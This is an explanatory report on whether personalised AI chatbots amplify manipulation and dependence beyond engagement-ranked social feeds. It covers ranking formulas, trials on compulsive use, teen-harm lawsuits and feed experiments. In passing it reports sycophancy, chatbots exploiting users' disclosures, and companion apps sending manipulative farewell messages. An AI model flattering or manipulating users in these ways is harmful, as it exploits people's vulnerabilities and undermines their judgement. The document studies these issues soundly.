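# Do personalised AI systems increase manipulation and dependence beyond engagement-driven platforms?

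## What is being compared, and what would count as amplification?

Engagement-driven platforms are services such as X, TikTok and YouTube that select and order content by predicted clicks, viewing time, replies and similar actions, usually to sell advertising. Personalised AI systems are generative AI systems, mostly chatbots, whose replies depend on the information they have about the individual user, including any saved from earlier conversations. Well before chatbots became common, critics accused the platforms of capturing attention, steering behaviour and exploiting vulnerable people, and some of those accusations have reached the courts. Critics now accuse personalised AI of the same things, and often add that it makes the harms worse. Judging that claim requires knowing how the two technologies differ, what manipulation and dependence are, and what "worse" would mean.

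### How a feed ranks posts

For each candidate post, a ranking system predicts how likely one particular user is to take each of several actions, such as liking, replying or reporting. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published its engagement formula, the first major platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In August 2026 X published much more of its code, including the current weights. Social Media Today listed the main ones: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

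Suppose the system has to rank two posts from strangers for one user. One is a photograph of a lake, and the other is a demand that cyclists pay road tax. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Action | Weight | Lake: chance | Lake: points | Cyclists: chance | Cyclists: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
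| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 8% | 0.400 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.1% | −0.234 |
| **Score** | | | **0.170** | | **0.206** |

The user is five times as likely to like the lake post, but the cycling post comes first because the system predicts that it will lead to an argument, and replies carry ten times the weight of likes. If the chance of a report rose from just 0.1% to 0.2%, the cycling post's score would drop to −0.028 and it would no longer come first.

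These weights apply to predictions about a single viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the repository, explains that reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a very large weight to affect the ranking at all. The real system predicts about sixty actions rather than four, and it then adjusts the total, for instance by lowering the scores of repeated posts from one author.

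Something like the invented example does happen. Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared the algorithmic and simpler chronological "Following" feeds of 715 X users with the values those users had stated in a survey. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest cause and that X had since changed it to favour friends' posts. Bier also said the change had cut such content by an order of magnitude, but that figure comes only from the company's side. The study shows that engagement is a poor guide to what people value, but it did not measure whether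 the posts harmed anyone.

### What a chatbot does differently

A feed chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot writes each reply and can take account of what the user has just objected to, explained or confessed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes both as versions of one loop, in which a service observes the user, infers something, adapts what it presents, influences the user and then updates on the response. A feed observes clicks, follows and time spent on a post, whereas a chatbot observes requests, corrections and disclosures, and can ask questions to obtain more of them.

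If someone cannot sleep, a feed may detect that they linger on videos about insomnia and show them more. The same person may tell a chatbot that they lie awake over a debt they have hidden from their spouse, and the chatbot can shape every later reply around that fact, which allows both better advice and more targeted pressure. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that social media inferred people's vulnerabilities, whereas chatbots have direct access to them.

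Li and colleagues think two further features could tighten the loop. Memory can carry an assumption, including a wrong one, from one day to the next. A general-purpose assistant also handles work, shopping and relationships in one place, so something a user says in one role can affect advice in another. They present all this as a hypothesis about design, and say explicitly that nobody has shown the resulting effects to be larger than those of a feed.

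Chatbots differ from engagement-driven platforms in that they converse with users, but the two overlap in both technology and harms. X states in its documentation that its ranking model is built on Grok, the company's language model. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) distinguish engagement harms, which concern behaviour such as session length, from affective harms, which concern a person's emotional life. They find examples of affective harms in recommender systems as well as chatbots.

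### Four things called personalisation

The term "personalised AI" covers at least four features, and a product can have any one of them without the others. In public debate, people tend to treat them as a single feature.

The simplest form of personalisation is to put facts about the user, such as age, occupation or political views, into the prompt, the text the model processes before replying. A memory feature stores facts or past conversations and feeds them into later replies. Neither changes the model itself, but training on user approval alters its parameters so that replies of the kind people rate highly become more likely. Such training is a form of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. It requires no knowledge of the individual, because a model that has learned what people in general like to hear can flatter a stranger. A friend-like persona needs no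 personal facts either, since developers can produce relationship-seeking behaviour, such as warmth, claimed feelings and self-disclosure, with a paragraph of instructions.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation through profile facts and through memory in a randomised trial. It analysed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, each randomly assigned to one of three groups. The profile group's chatbot had a summary of a survey the participant had completed beforehand, the memory group's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the control group's had neither. Participants in both personalised groups noticed the tailoring, but closeness to the chatbot grew at much the same rate in all three groups. Neither form of personalisation led people to accept more impossible suggestions in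 a test of over-reliance.

Memory may have had a small effect. The memory group's disclosures rose faster over the week, and its members accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions than the control group did, by 0.17 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people differ on an outcome). These results are tentative because they were exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The null results are also limited. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 SD, so it could have missed smaller ones, and it lasted only five days. They also told the model not to escalate the emotional tone, as it sometimes had in a pilot, which removed one way critics expect harm to arise.

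The evidence on the friend-like persona points the other way. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, varied persona and memory separately. Relationship-seeking behaviour affected users' attachment. Memory had no detectable effect on the chatbot's appeal or on users' social and emotional health, although it made people more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend than a tool. Studies of how profile facts affect persuasion have produced mixed results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments added little compared with changes in how developers trained or prompted the model, while Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. The evidence on training on approval is separate and mostly concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter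 the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A finding about any one of these four features is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

### Persuasion, manipulation and dependence

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does, by fair means or unfair. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them, hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness. A chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting with accurate figures on lung cancer is persuading without manipulating. It would be manipulating if it invented a shadow on the smoker's X-ray, even though the smoker is no worse off for quitting. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they measure only how far opinions moved.

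Manipulation can occur without anyone intending it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on social robots, distinguishes deliberate deceptive design from manipulation that emerges as a by-product of long personalised interaction. Exploiting vulnerability means taking advantage of a condition, such as youth, grief or debt, that makes a person easier to influence or harm.

Dependence is a continued or growing desire to use a system, where the user cannot easily control that desire or no longer gets a matching benefit from the use. Long hours of use are not enough to establish dependence. A blind person may have a chatbot describe photographs all day and benefit each time. Someone who returns every night for reassurance that no longer helps may be dependent even if they use the system for only twenty minutes. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) divides dependence into emotional, cognitive, practical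 and social kinds, and argues that it is most likely where the system becomes the easiest source of comfort or decisions. Isolation and shrinking social networks, which *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classes as social harms, are possible consequences of dependence and need to be measured separately.

European law offers a stricter test. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and point (1)(a), in the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, bans AI systems that meet all of the following conditions:

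- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision";
- people consequently take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Point (1)(b) does not require deception. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where the aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Under official guidance, "vulnerabilities" include emotional and cognitive susceptibility (DLA Piper, 2025), but the susceptibility must still stem from one of the listed grounds. A recently bereaved adult might therefore be vulnerable in the ordinary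 sense and still fall outside the provision.

That guidance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, dates from February 2025 and does not bind the courts. It extends the bans to general-purpose systems and uses a manipulative chatbot as an example. Before releasing such a product, the provider should take proportionate measures, such as safe design, technical safeguards and user control, to keep it from causing significant harm. The phrase "or the effect" and this duty to take precautions bring in systems that learn manipulative behaviour in training without anyone intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude them. An amending law, the Omnibus, has since brought the number of prohibited practices to ten, with two additions from 2 December 2026, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

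The Act's requirement of significant harm excludes much ordinary manipulation. For example, a companion app, a product built for ongoing social or romantic conversation with an AI character, may guilt a user into staying ten more minutes. That is manipulation by the definition above, but it is probably lawful under Article 5.

### What amplification could mean

A personalised AI system could amplify the harms of a feed if one conversation changes a person more than one session of scrolling does. It could also expose each person more often, or reach more people. Or it could do the same damage in a form that is harder to detect, so the damage lasts longer before anyone corrects it.

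A system can carry more risk per exposure and still cause less total harm. If a feed shows a million people 100 manipulative posts each, and each post has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious harm, the expected total is 100 cases. If a chatbot has five manipulative conversations with each of 100,000 people, at one chance in 10,000 per conversation, the expected total is 50. The chatbot is a hundred times as dangerous per exposure but causes half as many serious harms. This multiplication assumes that exposures act independently. Li and colleagues doubt that they do, since an early reply can change what the user asks for next, and they warn that harm may build up through replies that each look acceptable.

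The technologies differ most clearly in how easily outsiders can detect harm. Researchers can study much of a feed by collecting the public posts it surfaces. Only the user and the company see a chat, as Belli points out, so an outside auditor may have to ask users to donate their conversations. A lack of reported cases is therefore less reassuring for chats, though the difficulty of inspecting them is not evidence that they cause more harm.

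The choice of baseline matters as much. A trial that compares chatbots with and without memory isolates the effect of memory, but it doesn't show whether either kind is worse than a social media feed. The net effect also depends on whether an hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of scrolling or an hour with friends.

### Who expects what

Belli is among those who expect AI to repeat the harms of social media and exceed them, because companies again test their own products while holding far more intimate data. Hilbert, a researcher at UC Davis, shares the worry. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* reports that an audit of 59 chatbots by Hilbert and five students found steep growth in expressions of intimacy. Hilbert's explanation, which is an inference rather than a finding of the audit, is that intimacy draws out more data.

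The argument that fears exceed the evidence rests on results like those of Akbulut and colleagues. They observe that people often assume personalisation is highly influential, but that tests repeatedly fail to support this assumption. They work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells a personalised assistant, though they registered their main analyses in advance. They are not outright sceptics, as they want harm assessments to be based on measured effects and report some effects that deserve follow-up.

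Others hold that the outcome depends on design and incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ties psychological dependence specifically to products that developers have optimised for engagement, including some companions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, who found companion apps sending manipulative farewell messages to users who wanted to leave. One app, Flourish, sent none, and the review concludes that such messages are a design choice. One counterexample is enough to show that, but it doesn't show whether companies that earn more when users stay would also choose not to send them.

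## How much compulsive use did engagement-driven platforms cause?

People spend an average of more than two hours a day on social media, but long use alone does not show dependence. A better measure is how much of that time people would have chosen in advance not to spend.

In *Digital Addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used a randomised trial to estimate how much use is compulsive. They treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use more in the moment than they would have chosen beforehand. This is an economic definition, not a diagnosis. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder but has no entry for social media addiction.

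### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

For the trial, which ran from March to July 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the subject. Each participant installed an Android app that logged what was on the phone's screen every five seconds. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as "social media" use, which came to 153 minutes a day at the start. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes all browsing.

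A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. During that time, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps affects the desire to use them later, since otherwise the gap should have closed as soon as the payments stopped.

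Habit by itself is harmless. Someone who misses choir practice for three weeks may also go less often afterwards, without ever having been addicted to singing. To find out whether people were using apps more than they wanted, the researchers gave a separately randomised 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day. Once a participant reached it, the phone blocked the app, and most participants either had to wait up to 20 minutes for an extension or could not get one at all.

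A person who always does what they planned has no use for a tool that limits phone use, because they can simply put the phone down. Yet 89% of trial participants who were offered such a tool set limits, and 78% still had limits that constrained them in the last weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, though nobody paid them to set limits or cut their use. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

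Participants may have set limits to please the researchers, or without thinking much about it. The authors reply that people kept using the limits for twelve weeks, and that the reported benefits were two to three times as large among those who had most wanted to cut down. They concede that their surveys guided people through choosing a limit, and that the tool alone would probably have had less effect. It is also unclear why only 5% of the original sample already used an app to limit their phone time. Existing tools may be too easy to override, the volunteers may have been unusually keen, or the wasted time may not have been worth much to them.

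Participants in the control group also repeatedly underestimated their use over the next three weeks, by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and rewarded accurate predictions.

### From 22 minutes a day to 31%

The trial's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure is almost twice the measured effect of the limits, and it comes from a model that adds the long-run effect of habit. The model represents habit as a stock of past use that fades over time:

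habit stock next period = ρ × (habit stock now + use now)

Each period lasts three weeks. The rate at which the effect of the payments faded gives estimates of about 0.30 for ρ and about 1.15 minutes of added daily use for each minute of habit stock. If someone's use stays constant, their stock settles at 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43 minutes for each minute of use. That stock adds 0.43 × 1.15 ≈ 0.49 minutes of use, so habit accounts for about half of a person's steady use.

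In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the model takes this to be the whole direct effect of temptation. But using less also weakens the habit, which removes another 12 minutes (24.3 × 0.49), then another 6, and so on. The total is:

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the original 153 minutes. The trial observed about half of this reduction, and the model supplies the rest.

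The calculation assumes that demand changes linearly with price, that habits fade at a constant rate and that the limits removed temptation completely. The last assumption is cautious, because if the limits left some temptation in place, the true effect is larger. Most of the alternative calculations in the paper also gave higher figures. However, the model predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, whereas it shrank slightly over the twelve weeks. The paper suggests that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices, or that people's motivation wore off. If habits do respond differently, 31% may be too high, and the 16% that the trial measured directly is the safer figure.

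*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) restates the findings for policymakers and adds some cautions. The trial took place early in the pandemic, when screen time was high, and before short videos had spread across the platforms. The participants were not typical of American adults, although reweighting the sample to match the population raises the estimate. Self-control problems added an average of 48 minutes a day, but the effect varied widely, from less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

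The trial also doesn't show how much of the overuse the platforms' design caused, because it compared people with and without limits, and everyone saw the same kinds of feed. Some of the 48 minutes may be due to ranking by predicted engagement or to autoplay, and some to the appeal of gossip and friends, which would tempt people on a plainer service too. Allcott and colleagues call for research that separates features people would rather not have from features that are merely entertaining.

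### Whether people feel better when they use less

Overuse matters more if it makes people unhappy. Several trials have tested whether it does by getting people to cut down their use or deactivate their accounts, and Allcott and colleagues compile the results. All the effects in the table are on self-reported well-being.

| What participants did | For how long | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|
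| Cut use by 56 minutes a day for payment | Three weeks | +0.09 SD |
| Set their own time limits | Up to six weeks | +0.04 SD (not statistically significant) |
| Deactivated Facebook | Four weeks | +0.09 SD |
| Deactivated Facebook or Instagram | Five additional weeks | about +0.05 SD |

An improvement of 0.09 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th. That is small, but 25 to 40% of the average effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. In the 2020 trial of payments and limits, the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from zero.

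In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, 2020), leaving Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day for participants. They spent some of it watching television alone and some of it socialising with friends and family. They also knew less about the news at the end.

People can overuse a platform and still benefit from it overall. Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans roughly $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value users get from an individual platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. They also describe a study by Bursztyn and colleagues that complicates this comparison. Participants valued social media when asked about their own account alone, but the overall value turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use it. Some people therefore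 stay on social media because everyone they know is there, not simply because they enjoy it or lack self-control. A trial in which one person leaves while their friends stay cannot measure the effect of the whole group leaving.

### The dispute over teenagers

All of these trials enrolled adults, but most of the public argument is about teenagers. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects among their participants under 30. Their trial could not test how adolescents differ from adults, but they suspect that adolescents form habits more easily and notice them less, and say that adolescents may also gain more from the social contact.

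The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known case for substantial harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that childhood moved onto smartphones in the early 2010s and that this caused much of the later rise in teenage depression and anxiety. The timing is suggestive, but other things also changed in those years. Using survey data, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues found in 2022 that social media's link with poor mental health was stronger, especially among girls, when they separated it from other screen use such as television.

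Surveys like these cannot show whether the scrolling or the unhappiness came first. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer to an answer because Facebook opened to American colleges at different times from 2004. It compares students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at those that did not yet have it, and finds that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Because whole campuses joined at once, this comparison captures group effects that studies of individual deactivation miss. But the students were not young teenagers, and Facebook did not yet have an engagement-ranked feed or autoplaying video. The paper's explanation is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. If that is right, some of the harm attributed to addictive design would occur without it.

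Other researchers find little evidence of harm. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Twenge and Haidt object that the study counted all digital technology. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the wider literature in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) and concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. It accepted that some young people could be harmed. The psychologist Candice Odgers has argued that the causation may run the other way, with teenagers who are already struggling turning to social media more. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific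 Premise* (2026) makes the sceptical case against the court decisions described below.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a small average effect can coexist with serious harm to a few people. Suppose that social media lowers well-being by half a standard deviation in one teenager in ten and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is then 0.05 SD, which most researchers would call tiny, even though a class of 30 would contain three badly affected children. Nobody has shown that the harm is distributed this way, but the published averages do not rule it out. The causal studies support a modest average harm to adults and college students, while a large effect on teenagers as a whole remains unproven.

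At least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools by May 2026. Allcott and colleagues cite several studies in which such restrictions improved pupils' well-being, academic results or both. But these studies test the absence of phones during lessons, and a phone can distract a pupil even if it has no social media on it.

### The features on trial

American courts have meanwhile been deciding whether particular companies harmed individual users. A federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers challenged the products' design instead. They targeted features such as endless scrolling, which keeps loading posts so that the user never reaches an end, autoplay, which starts another video unless the user prevents it, and notifications, which bring back people who have left. Critics such as Techdirt object that this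 approach treats editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects.

The first of these cases to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old Californian, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports.

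The jurors saw internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract children and keep them on its apps. These are good evidence of the company's intent but weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because a company can try to hook children without succeeding. The defence pointed to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. Because this was a civil case, the jury only had to find it more likely than not that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's problems, a test that allows for other causes.

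The verdict establishes, subject to appeal, that two companies' negligence contributed substantially to one woman's suffering. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much each feature contributed. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

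### What the settlements leave open

The largest case ended without a finding. Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August, with an advisory jury. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was to make the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August, about a week into the trial.

The headline figure of $17 billion is the maximum Meta would pay over ten years. Meta's own figure of $18 billion includes more than $1 billion for Texas, which settled separately (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The states receive about $5.3 billion of the $17 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

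The settlement also changes the products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., on the same condition;
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours;
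- no visible counts of likes;
- the option of a feed that is not personalised.

The judge approved the deal the day it was announced, and it took effect the next day. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* notes that Meta denied the allegations and any liability. The payment shows that Meta preferred these terms to the risk of losing, which included penalties that the company itself had put at up to $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely or impossible. A defendant facing such a sum might settle even if it thought its case was good.

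In the autumn, the defendants in a second Los Angeles trial settled with two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna, who blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first, then Meta on 30 October during jury selection. Snap, the owner of Snapchat and the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). A case planned for July had also ended before trial. By early November, K.G.M.'s was still the only Los Angeles test case to have reached a verdict. There were more than 3,000 claims in that court's proceedings and a similar number in federal court.

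Courts choose such test cases, known as bellwethers, to learn how juries respond to a sample of similar claims. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, as saying that the sample yields no data if the parties keep dropping out by settling. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska thinks the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her, but are settling even cases they might win for fear of a massive verdict. Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner, believes Snap settled to keep damaging documents from the public. Either motive would explain the settlements, so they are weak evidence about whether the products caused the harm.

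Meta's new limits could eventually provide better evidence than the trials. An independent auditor will assess how well the protections work. The default limits end when a user turns 18, so researchers with access to the data could compare users just under 18 with those just over 18 to see how much use rebounds when the limits end.

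## How did platforms steer behaviour and exploit vulnerable people before generative AI?

A platform can influence people without keeping them online for longer. It may change what they see (exposure), what they do, such as clicking, buying or voting (behaviour), or what they think (belief). Each effect needs its own evidence, but critics often treat evidence of one as proof of another, usually by assuming that a different feed must change opinions. This matters for three practices that drew much of the criticism before chatbots: ranking posts by predicted engagement, matching advertisements to personal traits, and making money from people who are easy to deceive or wear down.

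### What engagement ranking shows people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for people with those they would have seen without it. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have contained. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

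Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both feeds, so any extra anger in the algorithmic feed must come from the ranking. This holds only in the short term, because over months the algorithm also influences who people follow.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
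| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

Participants liked the algorithm's overall selection very slightly more than the chronological feed, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but this extra time didn't show that people wanted the political tweets it selected.

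Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. This feed contained less anger and hostility because users had mostly screened out tweets from the opposing side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common as before. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. Because the simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, it is a rough guide to how a real platform would look if it ranked posts this way.

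Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with another alternative, a feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive conversation. The experiment compared this feed with engagement-based and chronological ones, using about 20 million posts over two months. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

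The Twitter audit is strong evidence about what users saw but much weaker evidence about what they believed, because participants reported their feelings about the opposing side immediately after reading each tweet, and nobody checked whether those feelings lasted until the next day.

### Whether a different feed changes minds

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* carries the researchers' own summary of three experiments:

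- Some users saw the newest posts first. They spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than users who kept the algorithm. Uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43%, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%.
- Others saw no reshared posts on Facebook. This cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 31%. These users also ended up knowing less about the news.
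- A further group saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Such sources normally supplied half of the median user's feed.

None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, the paper on the chronological feed, also found no significant change in political knowledge or in how far apart people stood on the issues.

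The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) argues that the small estimated effects on affective polarisation, all below 0.03 SD, don't rule out a much larger total effect. People were surveyed after about six weeks on average. Each experiment changed one person's feed while their friends, relatives and newspapers stayed the same, and Facebook had already reduced partisan content. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 SD would then become 0.3 to 0.6 SD, a large part of the 1.1 SD by which American affective polarisation rose over 40 years.

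Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media was the main cause of polarisation, which had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries adopted the same platforms without becoming more polarised.

Meta paid the research costs and could reject a proposed design on legal, privacy or practical grounds, but it had no power to censor the findings. The academics thought that three months might have been too short to change attitudes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said there was little evidence that social media causes harmful polarisation, which is a broader claim than the experiments can support.

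They were also limited because nearly all the participants had used the algorithmic feed for years, so the researchers could only test the effect of switching it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching an algorithmic feed on as well as off, without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

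Among those people, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

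Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those activists, so they would have kept seeing the posts even after returning to the chronological feed. If the same thing happened on Facebook, switching off the algorithm in 2020 would not have undone its earlier influence.

People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from those who accept the default. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but this adjustment could not account for personality. The opinion shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. A platform with a different owner or algorithm might have produced another result. The experiment also measured persuasion rather than manipulation.

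Ranking can also affect polarisation, at least when researchers design it to. Gauthier and colleagues cite a separate experiment on X in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down the feed changed how people felt about the other party. Platforms' ordinary algorithms clearly affect what people see and do, including how much time they spend and which accounts they follow. Their effects on belief are less certain, and the best evidence so far concerns opinions about current events on one platform.

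### Advertisements matched to personality

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for a person using data about them. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether it works better when the message suits the person's personality. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had "liked", but not by whether they were introverted or extraverted. The researchers therefore used a database of millions of users who had taken a personality test to find likes that indicated a trait. For example, fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted.

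They then ran three real campaigns. For a British beauty retailer, they wrote some advertisements for extraverted women and others for introverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences. They did the same for a crossword app, using openness to new experiences instead of extraversion. Finally, they promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was already mostly introverted, and compared the company's usual call to "intense action" with a gentler message about winding down after a hard day.

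| Product | People reached | Action | Matched ad | Other ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | 3,129,993 | Purchase | 0.015% | 0.010% |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | Installation | 0.66% | 0.51% |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | Installation | 0.37% | 0.32% |

The often-quoted claim that matching can increase purchases by half comes from the cosmetics campaign. The matched advertisements led to 238 purchases and the mismatched ones to 152, from audiences of similar size. Matching therefore produced about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached, and it made no difference to clicks. In the crossword campaign, matching increased installs almost entirely among people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app about as often whichever advertisement they saw.

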